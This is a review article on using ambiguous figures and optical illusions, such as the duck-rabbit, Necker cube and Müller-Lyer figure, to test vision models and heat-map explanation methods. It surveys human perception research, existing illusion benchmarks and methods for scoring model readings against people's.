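# Ambiguous Images and Optical Illusions as Tests of Machine Vision and of Explanation Methods

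## What ambiguous images are and why they are used as tests

An ambiguous image supports more than one interpretation, or reading, of what it shows. The best-known example is the duck-rabbit, a line drawing of an animal's head that can be seen as a duck facing left with its beak half open or as a rabbit facing right, with the beak as its ears. Psychologists have used ambiguous images for more than a century to study what the viewer contributes to seeing, and machine vision researchers now test computer models with them for much the same purpose.

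The earliest known version of the duck-rabbit appeared unsigned in *Fliegende Blätter*, a German humour magazine, on 23 October 1892, with a caption asking which animals are most like each other. *Harper's Weekly* printed its own version four weeks later, and the American psychologist Joseph Jastrow based his 1899 drawing on that one. According to MathWorld's *Rabbit-Duck Illusion*, Jastrow used the figure to point out that perception depends on mental activity as well as the stimulus. "There is a mind behind the eye", he wrote, as quoted in Artefacts of Writing's *Wittgenstein’s duck-rabbit.2* (2021). The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein later made the drawing famous in his *Philosophical Investigations*.

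Researchers give these images to two kinds of model. A classifier assigns a probability to each label in a fixed list and cannot give an answer outside that list. A vision-language model takes an image and text and answers in text. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) describes the usual design, in which one network encodes the image and a connecting module passes the result to a language model, which writes the answer. The paper also counts CLIP as a vision-language model, although CLIP only scores how well an image and a caption match. Given a list of captions to choose from, CLIP works as a classifier.

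### Four kinds of image, and whether each has a right answer

Whoever scores a model's answer has to know whether a right answer exists. Collections of "illusions" often mix images that differ on this point.

A two-reading image, called bistable in the research literature, has two incompatible interpretations that people see one at a time. Examples include the duck-rabbit, the Necker cube and the Rubin vase. The Necker cube is a wire-frame drawing without depth cues, in which either the lower-left or the upper-right square can be the front. It derives from a figure that the Swiss crystallographer Louis Albert Necker published in 1832. In the Rubin vase, which the Danish psychologist Edgar Rubin developed around 1915, viewers see either a white vase or two black profiles facing each other. When the interpretation switches, the cube changes in depth, the vase changes in which side of a contour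 counts as the object, and the duck-rabbit changes in which animal the shape depicts.

None of these images has one correct answer. "Duck" and "rabbit" are both right and "horse" is wrong, so ordinary accuracy cannot distinguish a model that answers "duck" from one that answers "rabbit". *Perceptual Phenomena Cannot Be Approached from a Single Perspective* argues that the artist's intention does not settle the matter either. It imagines the discovery of a lost diary in which Rubin sets out to draw a vase, leaves it unfinished late at night, and notices the two profiles only the next morning. According to the paper, it would be a mistake to conclude from the diary that the figure really contains a vase, because that gives one reading a higher standing than the other.

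In a measurable illusion, by contrast, a property such as length or brightness looks different from what it is. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length end in fins, and the line whose fins spread outwards looks longer. In the checker shadow illusion, two squares of a chequered board are the same grey, but the one in shadow looks lighter. Measuring the lines or the pixel values shows the correct answer, which usually differs from what people report. A test can therefore use either the measured value or the typical human report as its answer key, and a model that calls the lines equal matches the first but not the second. The tester has to decide in advance whether to ask about the measured or the perceived property.

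*Top-down influences on ambiguous perception* (Scocchia, Valsecchi and Triesch, 2014), a review of research on human vision, distinguishes stable illusions from alternating ones. Its example of a stable illusion is the hollow face, a concave mask that viewers see as a normal, convex face. Their perception does not switch between convex and concave, and they may still see a convex face even when they know the mask is hollow.

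Other images hide one object inside another or fuse the two. Newen, Hinkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Do you see what I see?*, built a collection of such images from pairs of animals, including a penguin inside a horse. The answer key lists the two animals the maker combined, and both names are correct. The key's weakness is that it records what the maker wanted in the picture, and only viewers can confirm that the second animal is visible. Newen and colleagues accepted either animal in one round of scoring and only one of the two in another. Unlike the duck-rabbit, an image of this kind need not force a choice, since "a horse with a penguin in it" can be a complete answer. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, similarly distinguish two-reading images from stylised pictures in which viewers make out a shape, much as they might see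 a face in a cloud, though they treat the two kinds as related.

Finally, people misread some ordinary photographs, and pictures of lunar craters are a standard example. A flat photograph lacks the depth information that two eyes provide, so viewers assume that light comes from above, and a crater can look like a plateau until they turn the picture upside down. There is a correct answer, because the photograph shows a real pit. But the pixels may not be enough to determine it, because both shapes fit the image when the direction of the sun is unknown. The scorer therefore has to get the facts of the scene from outside the image. A model that answers "plateau" is wrong, but it makes the same mistake that people make.

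### How people see a two-reading image

People who look at the duck-rabbit normally report seeing a duck or a rabbit, not both at once. But University of Alberta's *To see illusion, imagine ‘duck eats rabbit’* describes a study in which most people could see both when it was suggested that they imagine one animal about to eat the other. This suggests that seeing only one animal at a time is more a habit of interpretation than a fixed limit of the visual system.

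When people keep looking at an ambiguous image, their reading of it reverses, although the picture has not changed. The rate of reversal varies widely between people. Wilson, Hecker and colleagues (2023), in *Spontaneous Necker-cube reversals may not be that spontaneous*, showed 21 participants a lattice of nine Necker cubes for one second at a time, with blank gaps of 0.4 seconds, and found averages from 0 to about 18 reversals a minute. In earlier experiments that Wilson and colleagues review, reversals were most frequent with gaps of about 0.4 seconds and stopped with gaps of about two seconds. People can speed reversals up or slow them down on request, but they cannot prevent them entirely. Scocchia and colleagues report that people have better control over figures that flip in meaning, such as the duck-rabbit, than over the Necker cube.

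What a person sees in an ambiguous image depends partly on the image itself. Takatsuki and colleagues cite experiments in which a fairly small rotation of the duck-rabbit, or fixating on a different part of it, changed which animal people reported. *Bi-Stable Perception* notes that spontaneous reversals continue when people hold their gaze still, so eye position cannot be the only cause of switching.

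Expectations also affect which reading people see. Peter Brugger and Susanne Brugger reported in 1993 that Swiss viewers tended to see a rabbit at Easter and a bird in October. Most people see the Necker cube from above, possibly because they see real boxes from above far more often than from below. Scocchia and colleagues also review experiments in which observers were more likely to report a reading when it carried a reward. Other evidence suggests that a figure is more likely to reverse for people who have been told about its possible readings. This matters when testing a model, because a tester who asks "Is this a duck or a rabbit?" instead of "What is this?" reveals the possible readings.

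Perception researchers disagree about why people switch between readings of an ambiguous image. The classic account, which the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler proposed in 1940, is fatigue: the neurons that sustain the current reading tire until the rival reading takes over. Later models add mutual inhibition, in which the dominant group of neurons suppresses the other. Fatigue and inhibition alone tend to produce switches at regular intervals, but real switches are irregular, so modellers add random noise. Researchers dispute how much noise contributes. *The stabilization of visibility for sequentially presented, low-contrast objects* reports that faint objects became visible when fatigue would have made that less likely, and presents this as direct evidence of switching by chance alone. Other groups have fitted models to human data and place people in a middle range where neither fatigue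 nor noise dominates. Attention is another possible cause. A demanding second task slows reversals, but in several experiments it did not abolish them, so attention may adjust the rate without being needed to trigger a switch. *Double dissociation of the effects of volitional control on perceptual selection* (Bressler, Noah and colleagues, 2026) states that relatively little is known about what happens when people deliberately try to see one reading.

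Wilson and colleagues recorded electrical activity at the scalp and analysed the 15 participants whose perception reversed often enough. About a second before a reversal, activity differed from that before a stable trial. This difference did not appear when the computer caused the reversal by swapping between cubes with clear depth cues. A switch that feels sudden may therefore come at the end of a gradual loss of stability. That fits slow fatigue better than a single random disturbance, but it does not rule out noise.

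Tests of machines can mostly set this dispute aside, because the models in these studies process a still image once per question and do nothing equivalent to staring at it for a minute. Takatsuki and colleagues therefore chose two properties that don't require sustained viewing: whether cues can bias the report, and whether the report gives only one interpretation.

### The logic of the test

If two observers read the same image file differently, or one observer reads it differently under different conditions, the difference must come from the observer, because the pixels have not changed. For a model, the observer includes its training, its architecture and the question that accompanies the image. *Changing What You See by Changing What You Know* applies the same reasoning to people, arguing that if knowledge affects perception, the same physical input should sometimes look different depending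 on the viewer's state.

The duck-rabbit can reveal a model's general tendency to favor one answer, because the pixels support both. An ordinary photograph of a duck is much less useful for this, since a model could answer "duck" because of the pixels or because of a general tendency to answer "duck". Panagopoulou and colleagues used ambiguous images to compare models that had been trained on identical image-text data but contained different language models. The models' preferences did not consistently agree, which is a reason to look for the cause in the language model.

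The inference is sound only if the tester keeps the picture fixed. Rotating the duck-rabbit changes the pixels, so a rotation experiment shows which visual cues an observer uses but does not isolate what the observer adds. A vision-language model can also give different answers to the same question by chance, because it often picks its words at random from a set of probabilities. Takatsuki and colleagues dealt with this by reading the probabilities directly. If the duck-rabbit was in its training data, a model may also be recalling a caption.

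If the question includes a hint, the model might simply repeat the hinted word. Researchers can check for this with a control image, which is a matched image that lacks the ambiguity, or in which the part that causes the illusion is missing or reversed. Takatsuki and colleagues added hints such as "It starts with 'r'" to their question. The hint made "rabbit" more probable for the duck-rabbit, where the picture supports that reading, but "rabbit" stayed almost absent from the output for a matched image that contained only a duck.

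Even a clean result of this sort shows only that the cause lies in the observer, not where in the observer it lies. In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Agate (2026) asks where inside a vision-language model the commitment to one reading arises. Answering this requires explaining the model's output as well as recording it.

### Why the same images test explanations

An explanation method shows why a model gave a certain output. For images, it usually produces a heat map, also called a saliency map or attribution map, which marks how much each pixel or region contributed to that output. A concept-based explanation instead uses properties that people can name, such as stripes or the direction of an animal's gaze.

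A classifier assigns probabilities to both "duck" and "rabbit" for the same drawing, so a tester can request an explanation for each label while keeping the picture and the model fixed. The two explanations must differ, because one that fits both labels equally well does not explain why the classifier favored one of them. Ordinary photographs rarely test this. Heat maps for a photograph of a duck and a photograph of a rabbit will differ simply because the photographs differ, and a user can easily mistake that for insight into the model.

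In the duck-rabbit, the same strokes form the duck's beak and the rabbit's ears, and Newen and colleagues argue that a method that highlights important pixels could therefore return the same map for both animals. A person defending "duck" would probably mention something else, such as the fact that the animal is looking left. Newen and colleagues also cite gaze direction as one of the ways to tell the two readings apart.

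An explanation is faithful if it correctly shows what the model used, and informative if its user learns from it why the model gave one answer rather than the other. A single map for both labels is not informative, but it could still be faithful, since the model may have relied on the same strokes for both animals. Two clearly different maps would not prove that the method is faithful, because they could look like good explanations of the two readings and still misrepresent what the model did.

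## Choosing or making the images, and what existing collections lack

Images for these tests come from websites that collect illusions, programs that draw figures, image-generating models, or photographs of real scenes that people tend to misread. Each source has its own drawbacks, including a typical fault that often goes unnoticed until somebody tries to interpret a score.

### Scraping websites

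Scraping, in which a program downloads every image on a site, is the easiest way to get thousands of pictures. Williams and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Optical Illusions Images Dataset*, tried it when, to their knowledge, nobody had assembled such a dataset. They considered twelve websites and rejected most of them as too small or unsuitable. Visual Phenomena & Optical Illusions, one of those rejected, had many strong demonstrations but very few still images that work by themselves. The Illusion of the Year contest publishes only its winners, and the site's owner did not answer emails asking for the other entries. The two remaining sites were Mighty Optical Illusions, which yielded 6,436 images, and ViperLib, a library at the University of York, which yielded 1,454. The images came with each site's own categories and page titles.

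Those two counts add up to 7,890, but the paper's abstract gives 6,725 images plus a smaller set of 500 picked by hand, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The smaller set is probably more useful for testing, because the effect in each image is obvious to viewers without special instructions.

Williams and Yampolskiy then trained a classifier to sort the Mighty Optical Illusions images into that site's categories. They started from a network that already recognised ordinary images and retrained only its last few layers. An image could belong to several categories, but the classifier did not account for this. The paper reports that the classifier did significantly better than chance and shows a grid of true against predicted categories, but gives no accuracy figure. Even high accuracy would have revealed little about illusions, because a network can distinguish the categories by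 how their images look without misjudging a length or a shade of grey.

Williams and Yampolskiy tried and failed to generate new illusions with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. After seven hours of training on a hand-picked subset of images, it had produced nothing of value, and its outputs hardly varied. They had not tuned the settings, so this was a weak test of the method, but they also had two reasons to expect poor results. Researchers who had generated realistic faces had 30,000 training images, whereas Williams and Yampolskiy put the number of still illusions in the low thousands and the number of distinct kinds at perhaps a few dozen. And an artist can look at an illusion and adjust it, while a GAN trained on finished illusions gets no feedback on how its images look to a person. They suggested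 adding human feedback during training, or training the generator to fool a computer model of human vision.

The main problem with testing models on scraped images is that the images were already public. Companies scrape the same web for training data, so a model may have been trained on the images along with page titles that name the effect. The site's categories are also a poor answer key, because they don't record which lines are equal, which readings a picture supports or what viewers reported.

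Careful manual work can make an answer key more reliable. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Believing?*, built VIA-Bench from images on specialised websites and in existing datasets. Its 1,004 multiple-choice questions cover illusions and visual anomalies, such as a hand with six fingers. The team wrote plausible wrong options by hand, and a second annotator checked the answers. They shuffled the options and randomly reversed the wording of yes-or-no questions so that a model could not gain by favouring "A" or "yes". They also filtered out ambiguous images, which makes sense for a benchmark that needs one correct answer per question but makes it less useful to anyone looking for images with two readings.

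### Drawing figures by program

When a program draws an illusion, researchers can know exactly what the image contains. Biscione, Yin and colleagues (2024) used this to build MindSet: Vision, a toolbox of 30 image datasets, each based on a finding from experimental psychology, with code for regenerating them. The illusions include the Müller-Lyer figure, the checker shadow and the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks larger or smaller depending on the size of the circles around it.

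A user can regenerate the set with a different image size, background, stroke colour or number of samples. If a model calls the upper of two equal lines longer but changes its answer when the strokes turn from black to blue, the illusion did not cause the first answer. A tester can also lengthen one line in small steps until the model calls the two equal. The size of that correction measures the strength of the illusion much more finely than a single yes or no.

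Biscione and colleagues argue for this approach because most benchmarks that compare networks with people use unmanipulated natural images, which contain confounds. In such images, an object's shape and texture usually indicate the same label, so a network that relies on texture can give the same answers as people who rely on shape. Distinguishing the two strategies requires images in which shape and texture indicate different labels.

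For the size illusions, the toolbox also includes images with the same elements scrambled so that no illusion arises. Because many networks cannot answer a question about size, the tester uses these images to train a decoder, a small add-on that reads a quantity from the network's internal activity. For the Ebbinghaus figure, the tester trains the decoder on scrambled images to estimate the size of the centre circle, then runs it on the intact figure. An error alone would be weak evidence of an illusion, because the decoder was not trained on intact figures. Stronger evidence would be an error in the same direction as the human one that reverses when large surrounding circles replace small ones.

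Other researchers can reuse such a toolbox on models its makers did not test. Biscione and colleagues demonstrated theirs on ResNet-152, an image classifier, and *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) later used it to generate 22 tests for vision-language models.

In *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) used the easier method of editing existing pictures to build their benchmark, GVIL. They collected 16 originals from the research literature and online sources, including the demonstration site that Williams and Yampolskiy had decided not to use. They then changed features that do not affect the illusion, such as the colour of the objects in a size illusion, which gave them 100 images and 1,600 test items.

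GVIL's most useful feature is that it pairs its images. For questions about whether two objects are the same, each illusion is paired with an image without the illusion. A model that answers "same" for the plain image and "different" for the illusion matches human perception, while one that answers "same" for both matches the actual pixels. A model that answers "different" for the plain image cannot make the comparison, so Zhang and colleagues exclude that case from the illusion score. For the other questions, each illusion is paired with a flipped version that reverses the expected answer, and the model has to get both right. This detects models that answer from the wording of the question alone.

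Biscione and colleagues note that networks often recognise line drawings poorly unless they have trained on them, so a network may fail on a drawn illusion because of the drawing style rather than the illusion. Drawing by program also requires a rule for the figure, which is easy to write for two lines with fins or a Necker cube, but nobody has a simple rule for a figure that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. A newly drawn copy still shows a known illusion, and a model trained on text about the Müller-Lyer figure may recognise a new copy as easily as an old one.

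### Generating images with a diffusion model

The GAN of 2018 had to learn what an illusion is from a few hundred or a few thousand examples. *Visual Anagrams* (2023) avoids that step by using an existing text-to-image model without further training, and it needs no explicit model of human perception. It produces images that show one thing in one orientation and something else after a rotation or another rearrangement. It also works for three or four views, and for jigsaw puzzles with two solutions.

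The underlying system is a diffusion model, a network that has learned to estimate the noise in a noisy picture. To generate an image, the model starts from pure random noise and removes some of the estimated noise at each step, guided by a text prompt. *Visual Anagrams* changes only how the model arrives at that estimate. Take a picture that should show a duck upright and a rabbit after a quarter turn. There are two views, "leave as is" and "turn by 90 degrees", each with its own prompt. Each step then runs as follows:

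1. Apply each view to the current noisy picture, which gives one upright copy and one turned copy.
2. Estimate the noise in the upright copy with the duck prompt and in the turned copy with the rabbit prompt.
3. Turn the second estimate back, so that both estimates refer to the same pixels.
4. Average the two estimates, remove noise from the picture according to the average, and go on to the next step.

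With $N$ views the combined estimate is

$$\tilde{\epsilon}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i^{-1}\big(\epsilon_\theta(v_i(x_t),\, y_i,\, t)\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $v_i$ is the $i$-th view, $v_i^{-1}$ is its inverse, $y_i$ is the prompt for that view, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise estimate.

The formula only makes sense for views that can be undone. The view should also keep random noise statistically the same, because the network has learned to handle only that kind of noise. A quarter turn does this because it only moves pixels, but a turn of 37 degrees also blends neighbouring pixels, which changes the noise.

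Averaging the two estimates makes every step a compromise between the prompts. If the duck estimate at some pixel is 0.4 and the rabbit estimate is −0.2, the average is 0.1, so the pixel moves slightly towards the duck and away from the rabbit. Where the two estimates agree, the average keeps the full change. An earlier approach, which *Diffusion-based Visual Anagram as Multi-task Learning* (2024) credits to Tancik, alternates between the views, removing noise for one prompt and then for the other.

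*Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026) describes two ways the compromise between views can fail. The views may require incompatible structures, which leaves stiff, unnatural blends, or their different meanings may weaken each other in the image. Both problems are worse in models that work on a compressed version of the image and take few steps. These flaws can confound a test of machine vision, since a model may identify only the duck because the generator drew a poor rabbit.

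An anagram can also be unambiguous in both of its intended orientations. If it is plainly a duck upright and plainly a rabbit after a quarter turn, any ambiguity lies at some angle in between. To find that angle for the 50 duck-rabbit anagrams they made with this method, Takatsuki and colleagues rotated each picture, fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's relative probabilities for "bird" and "rabbit", and took the angle at which the curve crossed 50%. The two readings may balance at a different angle for people.

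Depending on the model under test, the model's report reversed at some angle for 37 to 44 of the 50 images, and the aggregate analyses use only those images. This selection is reasonable for studying what happens inside a model when its report reverses, but it cannot show how readily models reverse, because the images were selected for producing a reversal. Another vision-language model had already screened the images for validity, so it would be worth asking human viewers whether they see both animals.

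Prompting a commercial image generator avoids the mathematics but is laborious. Newen and colleagues needed about 150 prompts for each image they accepted into Ambivision, their collection of animals hidden in other animals. They name the generator's internal biases as a major limitation. Text-to-image models can also produce a series of images that changes gradually from one concept to another, so a tester can look for the point where an observer's answer changes.

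### Collecting real photographs

Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, object to artificial images because the classic figures appear in models' training data and because synthetic pictures contain small logical errors that can reveal the answer. Their benchmark, IllusionReasoning, consists of 650 unedited photographs of real scenes that people misread, for example because an object blends into its background or because perspective distorts its size.

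The team searched the web for "optical illusions in the real world" and discarded pictures that were blurry, irrelevant or restricted by copyright. Each remaining picture came with a record of what the uploader had first taken it for and what it actually showed, which serves as the answer key. Three annotators independently reported their first impressions, and the team kept a picture only if those impressions matched the recorded mistake. The annotators then sorted the pictures by cause, settling disagreements by majority vote. The finished set has more than 3,000 questions, many of them open-ended because a model can often guess the answer to a yes-or-no question.

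Checking the images takes most of the effort. Few other collections test each image on new viewers to confirm that it misleads them. Three annotators are enough to remove images that fail to mislead, but not to estimate what percentage of people an image would fool.

The claim that real photographs avoid memorisation is less convincing. Photographs found by searching for optical illusions are already on the open web, quite possibly beside an explanation of the trick. Zhao and colleagues kept overlap with two earlier benchmarks below 3% for one and 10% for the other, but a photograph absent from both could still be in a model's training data. A tester who wants photographs that no model has seen would have to take new ones.

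### The collections side by side

Zhao and colleagues also describe three earlier benchmarks. HallusionBench uses groups of control images to separate visual errors from language habits. IllusionVQA covers 12 categories and tests whether models can locate geometric inconsistencies. IllusionBench+ adds colour-blindness tests and "trap" illusions, which resemble a famous illusion without being one. AmbiBench, by Ma and colleagues (2026), is the largest set of ambiguous images in the table. Agate, who drew on it for a smaller set, reports that it contains 2,238 images.

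The table's entries for HallusionBench, IllusionVQA and IllusionBench+ are based on Zhao and colleagues, and the AmbiBench entry is based on Agate. A dash means that the entry's source does not report the item, so in those four rows a dash is weak evidence that the collection lacks it.

| Collection | Size | Source | Kind | Recorded human responses | Control images | Marked regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
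| GVIL, Zhang and colleagues | 100 images from 16 originals; 1,600 test items | Literature and websites, then edited | Measurable illusions of colour and size | Expected answers, checked by at least three team members | Illusion-free and flipped partners | Boxes around the compared objects |
| HallusionBench | – | – | Language hallucinations and visual illusions | – | Visual control groups | – |
| IllusionVQA | 435 questions | Includes 60 real-scene images | 12 categories of illusion | – | – | Task of locating geometric inconsistencies |
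| Panagopoulou and colleagues | 29 images, 116 manipulations | Gathered by hand | Two-reading images | Comparison with human subjects | – | – |
| IllusionBench+ | – | Many synthetic images | Illusions, colour-blindness tests | – | Trap illusions | – |
| Ambivision, Newen and colleagues | Over 200 images | Generated with ChatGPT | One animal hidden in another | – | – | Boxes, eye positions, gaze directions |
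| VIA-Bench, Hou and colleagues | 1,004 questions | Websites and earlier datasets | Illusions and anomalies | Accuracy, 93.30% on average | – | Arrows or letters in some images |
| AmbiBench | 2,238 images | – | Ambiguous images | – | – | – |
| IllusionReasoning, Zhao and colleagues | 650 images, over 3,000 questions | Web search | Misread photographs | First impressions of three annotators, used as a filter | – | – |
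| Anagrams of Takatsuki and colleagues | 50 images | Generated with *Visual Anagrams* | Duck-rabbits that change with rotation | – | Duck alone, rabbit alone, both side by side | – |
| Set of Agate | 83 images | 29 from Panagopoulou and colleagues, 53 from AmbiBench, one drawn by program | Two-reading images | – | Single-reading pictures, checked by hand | – |

### What is missing

The sizes in the table overstate how many different figures there are. GVIL's 1,600 items come from 16 originals, so one oddity in how a model handles one original can affect a hundred items. Of Agate's 83 images, 69 fall into six groups, which include 12 duck-rabbits, 16 faces and vases, and 14 Necker cubes. Takatsuki and colleagues' anagrams are 50 new drawings of the same two animals. They can show that a result does not depend on one famous drawing, but not that it holds for other pairs. Ambivision is better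 for testing other pairs because it combines many different animals, although its hidden animals do not always force a choice as the duck-rabbit does. AmbiBench may well be the best remedy for this lack of variety in two-reading images. Pooling collections adds fewer new images than their sizes suggest, because they borrow from each other. Agate's set and that of Panagopoulou and colleagues, for example, have 29 pictures in common.

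Images that no model has trained on are just as scarce. Those collected from websites, textbooks and search engines were already public, so models may have trained on them. Generated sets such as Ambivision and the anagrams were new when their makers tested models on them, but now that they are published, later training data can include them. The lasting solution is a procedure for generating new images. *Visual Anagrams* can supply unpublished pictures for a test, and MindSet: Vision can do the same for measurable illusions, though only with new examples of known types.

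The column for human responses mixes different kinds of data. GVIL records the answers its own team judged people would give under each illusion. VIA-Bench tested people but scored them against the true answer. Their score of 93.30% shows that people can usually work out what is in the picture, but it doesn't measure what they saw at first glance. IllusionReasoning asked for first impressions, then used them to discard pictures, so it keeps only one agreed mistake per photograph.

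For a two-reading image, the tester needs the share of viewers who report each reading first. Suppose that 80 viewers in 100 see the duck and 20 see the rabbit. A model that gives the two equal probability then differs from people, and a list of acceptable answers would not reveal the difference. Such counts should come with the exact question viewers were asked and the circumstances, because the season alone can shift what people see in the duck-rabbit. Panagopoulou and colleagues compared models with human subjects on 29 images, but none of the larger collections in the table reports these shares.

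Newer work has paid more attention to controls. The 116 manipulations that Panagopoulou and colleagues applied are not controls in the sense used here, because a tinted duck-rabbit still has both readings. Agate added between 8 and 27 single-reading pictures for each reading in the six groups, most of them generated, and rejected any in which the other reading was visible. Descending stairs and a cube seen from below stayed ambiguous in the generator's output, so Agate ended up with only 8 pictures of the stairs and 15 of the cube, and supplemented the cubes with solid ones drawn by program. Agate's controls for the duck-rabbit are also mostly ducks and rabbits in ponds and fields, which differ from a line drawing in much more than the number of readings. Takatsuki and colleagues matched the style of their controls to the ambiguous images. They also included a picture with both animals side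 by side, to test whether a model that names one animal in an ambiguous image names two when two are present.

The last column contains the least information, yet it matters most for judging an explanation method. To check a heat map, a tester needs to know which part of the image separates one reading from the other. GVIL draws boxes around the objects that the question is about. In an Ebbinghaus figure, it boxes the two circles being compared but not the surrounding circles, which cause the illusion. Ambivision goes further and marks the eye and the direction of gaze of both animals. But it chose those features because they were expected to distinguish the animals, and it reports no test of whether viewers rely on them. For the duck-rabbit itself, Takatsuki and colleagues reuse some measured evidence, a map by Hsu and Chen (2025) of where people's eyes rested when they reported each animal.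 The map covers only that figure, and a model may base its answer on different parts of the image from the ones people look at.

A better annotation might be the smallest edit that removes one reading and leaves the other intact, as confirmed by viewers. The edited image would serve as a control, and the edit would also mark a region. If the edit also changed a model's answer, the tester could check whether a heat map for that model highlights the edited region, as it should.

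## Comparing a model's reading with people's

An image with two readings has no single correct answer, so testers judge a model against how people's answers divide between the two readings. The result depends on how many people they ask and whether the people and the model get the same question.

### Recording what people see

The simplest thing to record is the first reading, the interpretation a person sees on first looking at a picture. In *Do ambiguous images provide psychological insights?*, Wiseman and Watt (2025) collected first readings of four well-known figures from 300 people recruited online. For the duck-rabbit, 213 people chose the duck, 85 the rabbit and 2 neither. For a drawing that can be a younger or an older woman, 226 chose the younger, 69 the older and 5 neither. The horse-seal, which Fisher created in 1968 for research on ambiguous images, was the most one-sided, with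 275 people seeing a horse or donkey and only 21 seeing a seal.

The printed counts for the Rubin vase are 180 for the vase, 103 for the faces and 7 for neither, which add up to 290. The paper's correlations use the same 180 and 103, so the 7 is probably a misprint for 17.

A share based on 300 people is fairly precise. If a proportion $p$ of $n$ people report a reading, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the duck this is about 2.6 percentage points, so the true share in the population sampled is probably between 66% and 76%.

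Also, the share might well have been different if Wiseman and Watt had asked "What is this?" Instead, they told participants that the picture "can be viewed in different ways", asked what they had seen when they first looked, and offered the two readings plus "neither or something else". People therefore learned the possible readings before they answered, and had to recall their first glance.

What people see also depends on who is asked, though it is less clear how much. In 1953 nearly 4,000 people sent the BBC postcards describing what they saw in the duck-rabbit. According to Wiseman and Watt, a later analysis found that men saw the duck more often than women did, and that older people were more likely to see the rabbit. Their own data show no link between age and responses to the duck-rabbit, with a correlation of 0.003. However, only 15 of their 300 participants were over 60, so they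 could have missed an effect confined to old age. Personality and thinking style hardly matter, since neither had a correlation above 0.17 with responses to any of the four figures.

Culture and season may matter more. Wiseman and Watt describe an experiment in which Australians were more likely than Americans to see a kangaroo in an outline that can also be a whale. The Easter effect that Brugger and Brugger found in Switzerland appeared in both children and adults. Takatsuki and colleagues tested for a similar effect in models by adding "It's Easter." to the question, which made rabbit-related output more probable. This matches the direction of the human result, but the models' cue was an explicit sentence, while the Swiss viewers were simply asked at a certain time of year.

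A single share does not show how close people are to reporting the other reading. To measure that, a tester can rotate the picture in small steps and find the angle at which half of the viewers report each animal. Moreno Sánchez, Aznar Casanova and Torro Alves (2016), in *How does the mind handle uncertainty in ambiguous figures?*, briefly showed observers 17 rotations of an ambiguous figure and asked for quick responses. The observers did not switch at a sharp cut-off. Each rotation had some probability of falling into either category, which depended on how close it was to a typical example. An S-shaped curve describes this kind of gradual change:

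$$P(\text{rabbit}\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\theta_0)/s}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle of the picture, $\theta_0$ is the angle at which the readings balance, and $s$ is the number of degrees over which the change is spread. A smaller $s$ gives a steeper curve.

Fitting the curve separates a difference in the balance point, $\theta_0$, from a difference in how gradually the answers change with angle, $s$. These can't be distinguished from a single picture. Suppose that people and a model both balance at 10 degrees, but $s$ is 10 for people and 2 for the model. With the picture upright, at 0 degrees, 73% of people report a duck and the model gives "duck" a probability of 99%. The model seems to prefer ducks much more strongly, but it has the same balance point as people and only changes its answer more abruptly. A model with a different $\theta_0$ would be biased relative to people.

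Moreno Sánchez and colleagues report that when the figure leaves observers uncertain, as it does at the balance point, the observer and the context can affect responses more than the physical properties of the picture. A tester comparing balance angles should therefore keep the instructions and viewing conditions the same at every angle.

Rotation only works for figures whose reading changes as they turn. In *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) instead generate a series of images between two concepts by moving in steps through the numerical space that a vision-language model uses for both pictures and words. They then compare where in the series people and classifiers change their answers, and how sharply. The classifiers' switching points differed from people's and from the middle of the series. The guidance scale,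 a setting that controls how closely an image generator follows its instructions, affected bias and sensitivity in both people and classifiers. Testers should hold that setting constant, or they may mistake its effect for a difference between observers.

Eye tracking data can also be compared with a model's reading. Takatsuki and colleagues moved a red circle across the duck-rabbit and compared its effect on the model's answers with Hsu and Chen's map of people's eye positions. "Rabbit" became more probable when the circle was near the rabbit's mouth, and "duck" when it was near the duck's beak, which broadly resembles the human map. But the circle changes the model's answer, whereas a gaze map only records where people looked. Wimmer and Doherty, in *Investigating children's eye-movements*, tracked children aged three to five and found no significant difference in eye movements between those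 who reversed ambiguous figures and those who did not. They conclude that looking at specific parts is not enough to see both readings. Gaze data can therefore suggest which parts go with which reading, but they are a weaker basis for comparison than people's reports.

### Three ways to question a model

A tester can score candidate labels, ask for a free description, or make the model choose between readings. The choice of method can affect whether the same model appears to favor one reading.

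To score labels, the tester gives the model the picture, an opening such as "A photo of" and one candidate label, and reads how probable that label is as a continuation. The tester repeats this for the other label and converts the two scores into shares. Panagopoulou and colleagues illustrate this with a Rubin vase for which "two faces" scores −7.8 and "a vase" scores −4.5. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so the share for the faces is

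$$P(\text{two faces})=\frac{e^{-7.8}}{e^{-7.8}+e^{-4.5}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{3.3}}\approx 0.04$$

and the share for the vase is about 0.96. The published figure prints 0.05 and 0.95, a small slip that rounding in the scores does not explain.

The 0.96 means that "a vase" is about 27 times as probable as "two faces", not that the model would call the picture a vase 96% of the time. The two shares would add up to 1 even if neither label fit the picture. If −4.5 is the score of the whole label, "a vase" has a probability of only about 1%, and nearly all the rest belongs to answers that the tester never scored.

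Takatsuki and colleagues used a variant that avoids some of this. They asked the model to list every animal in the image, started its answer with "I see a", and read the probability of each possible next word. Because the answer isn't limited to a fixed set of words, a tester can see the two animals' total probability before comparing them.

A request to describe an image freely doesn't mention the possible readings, so it is the best way to learn what a model reports without hints, but the answers then have to be sorted. Agate collected 40 descriptions for each of 83 images from LLaVA-1.6-7B, a freely available vision-language model, and had a second language model classify the 3,320 results. In a check of 30 descriptions at each stage, the second model's classifications agreed with manual ones at least 95% of the time.

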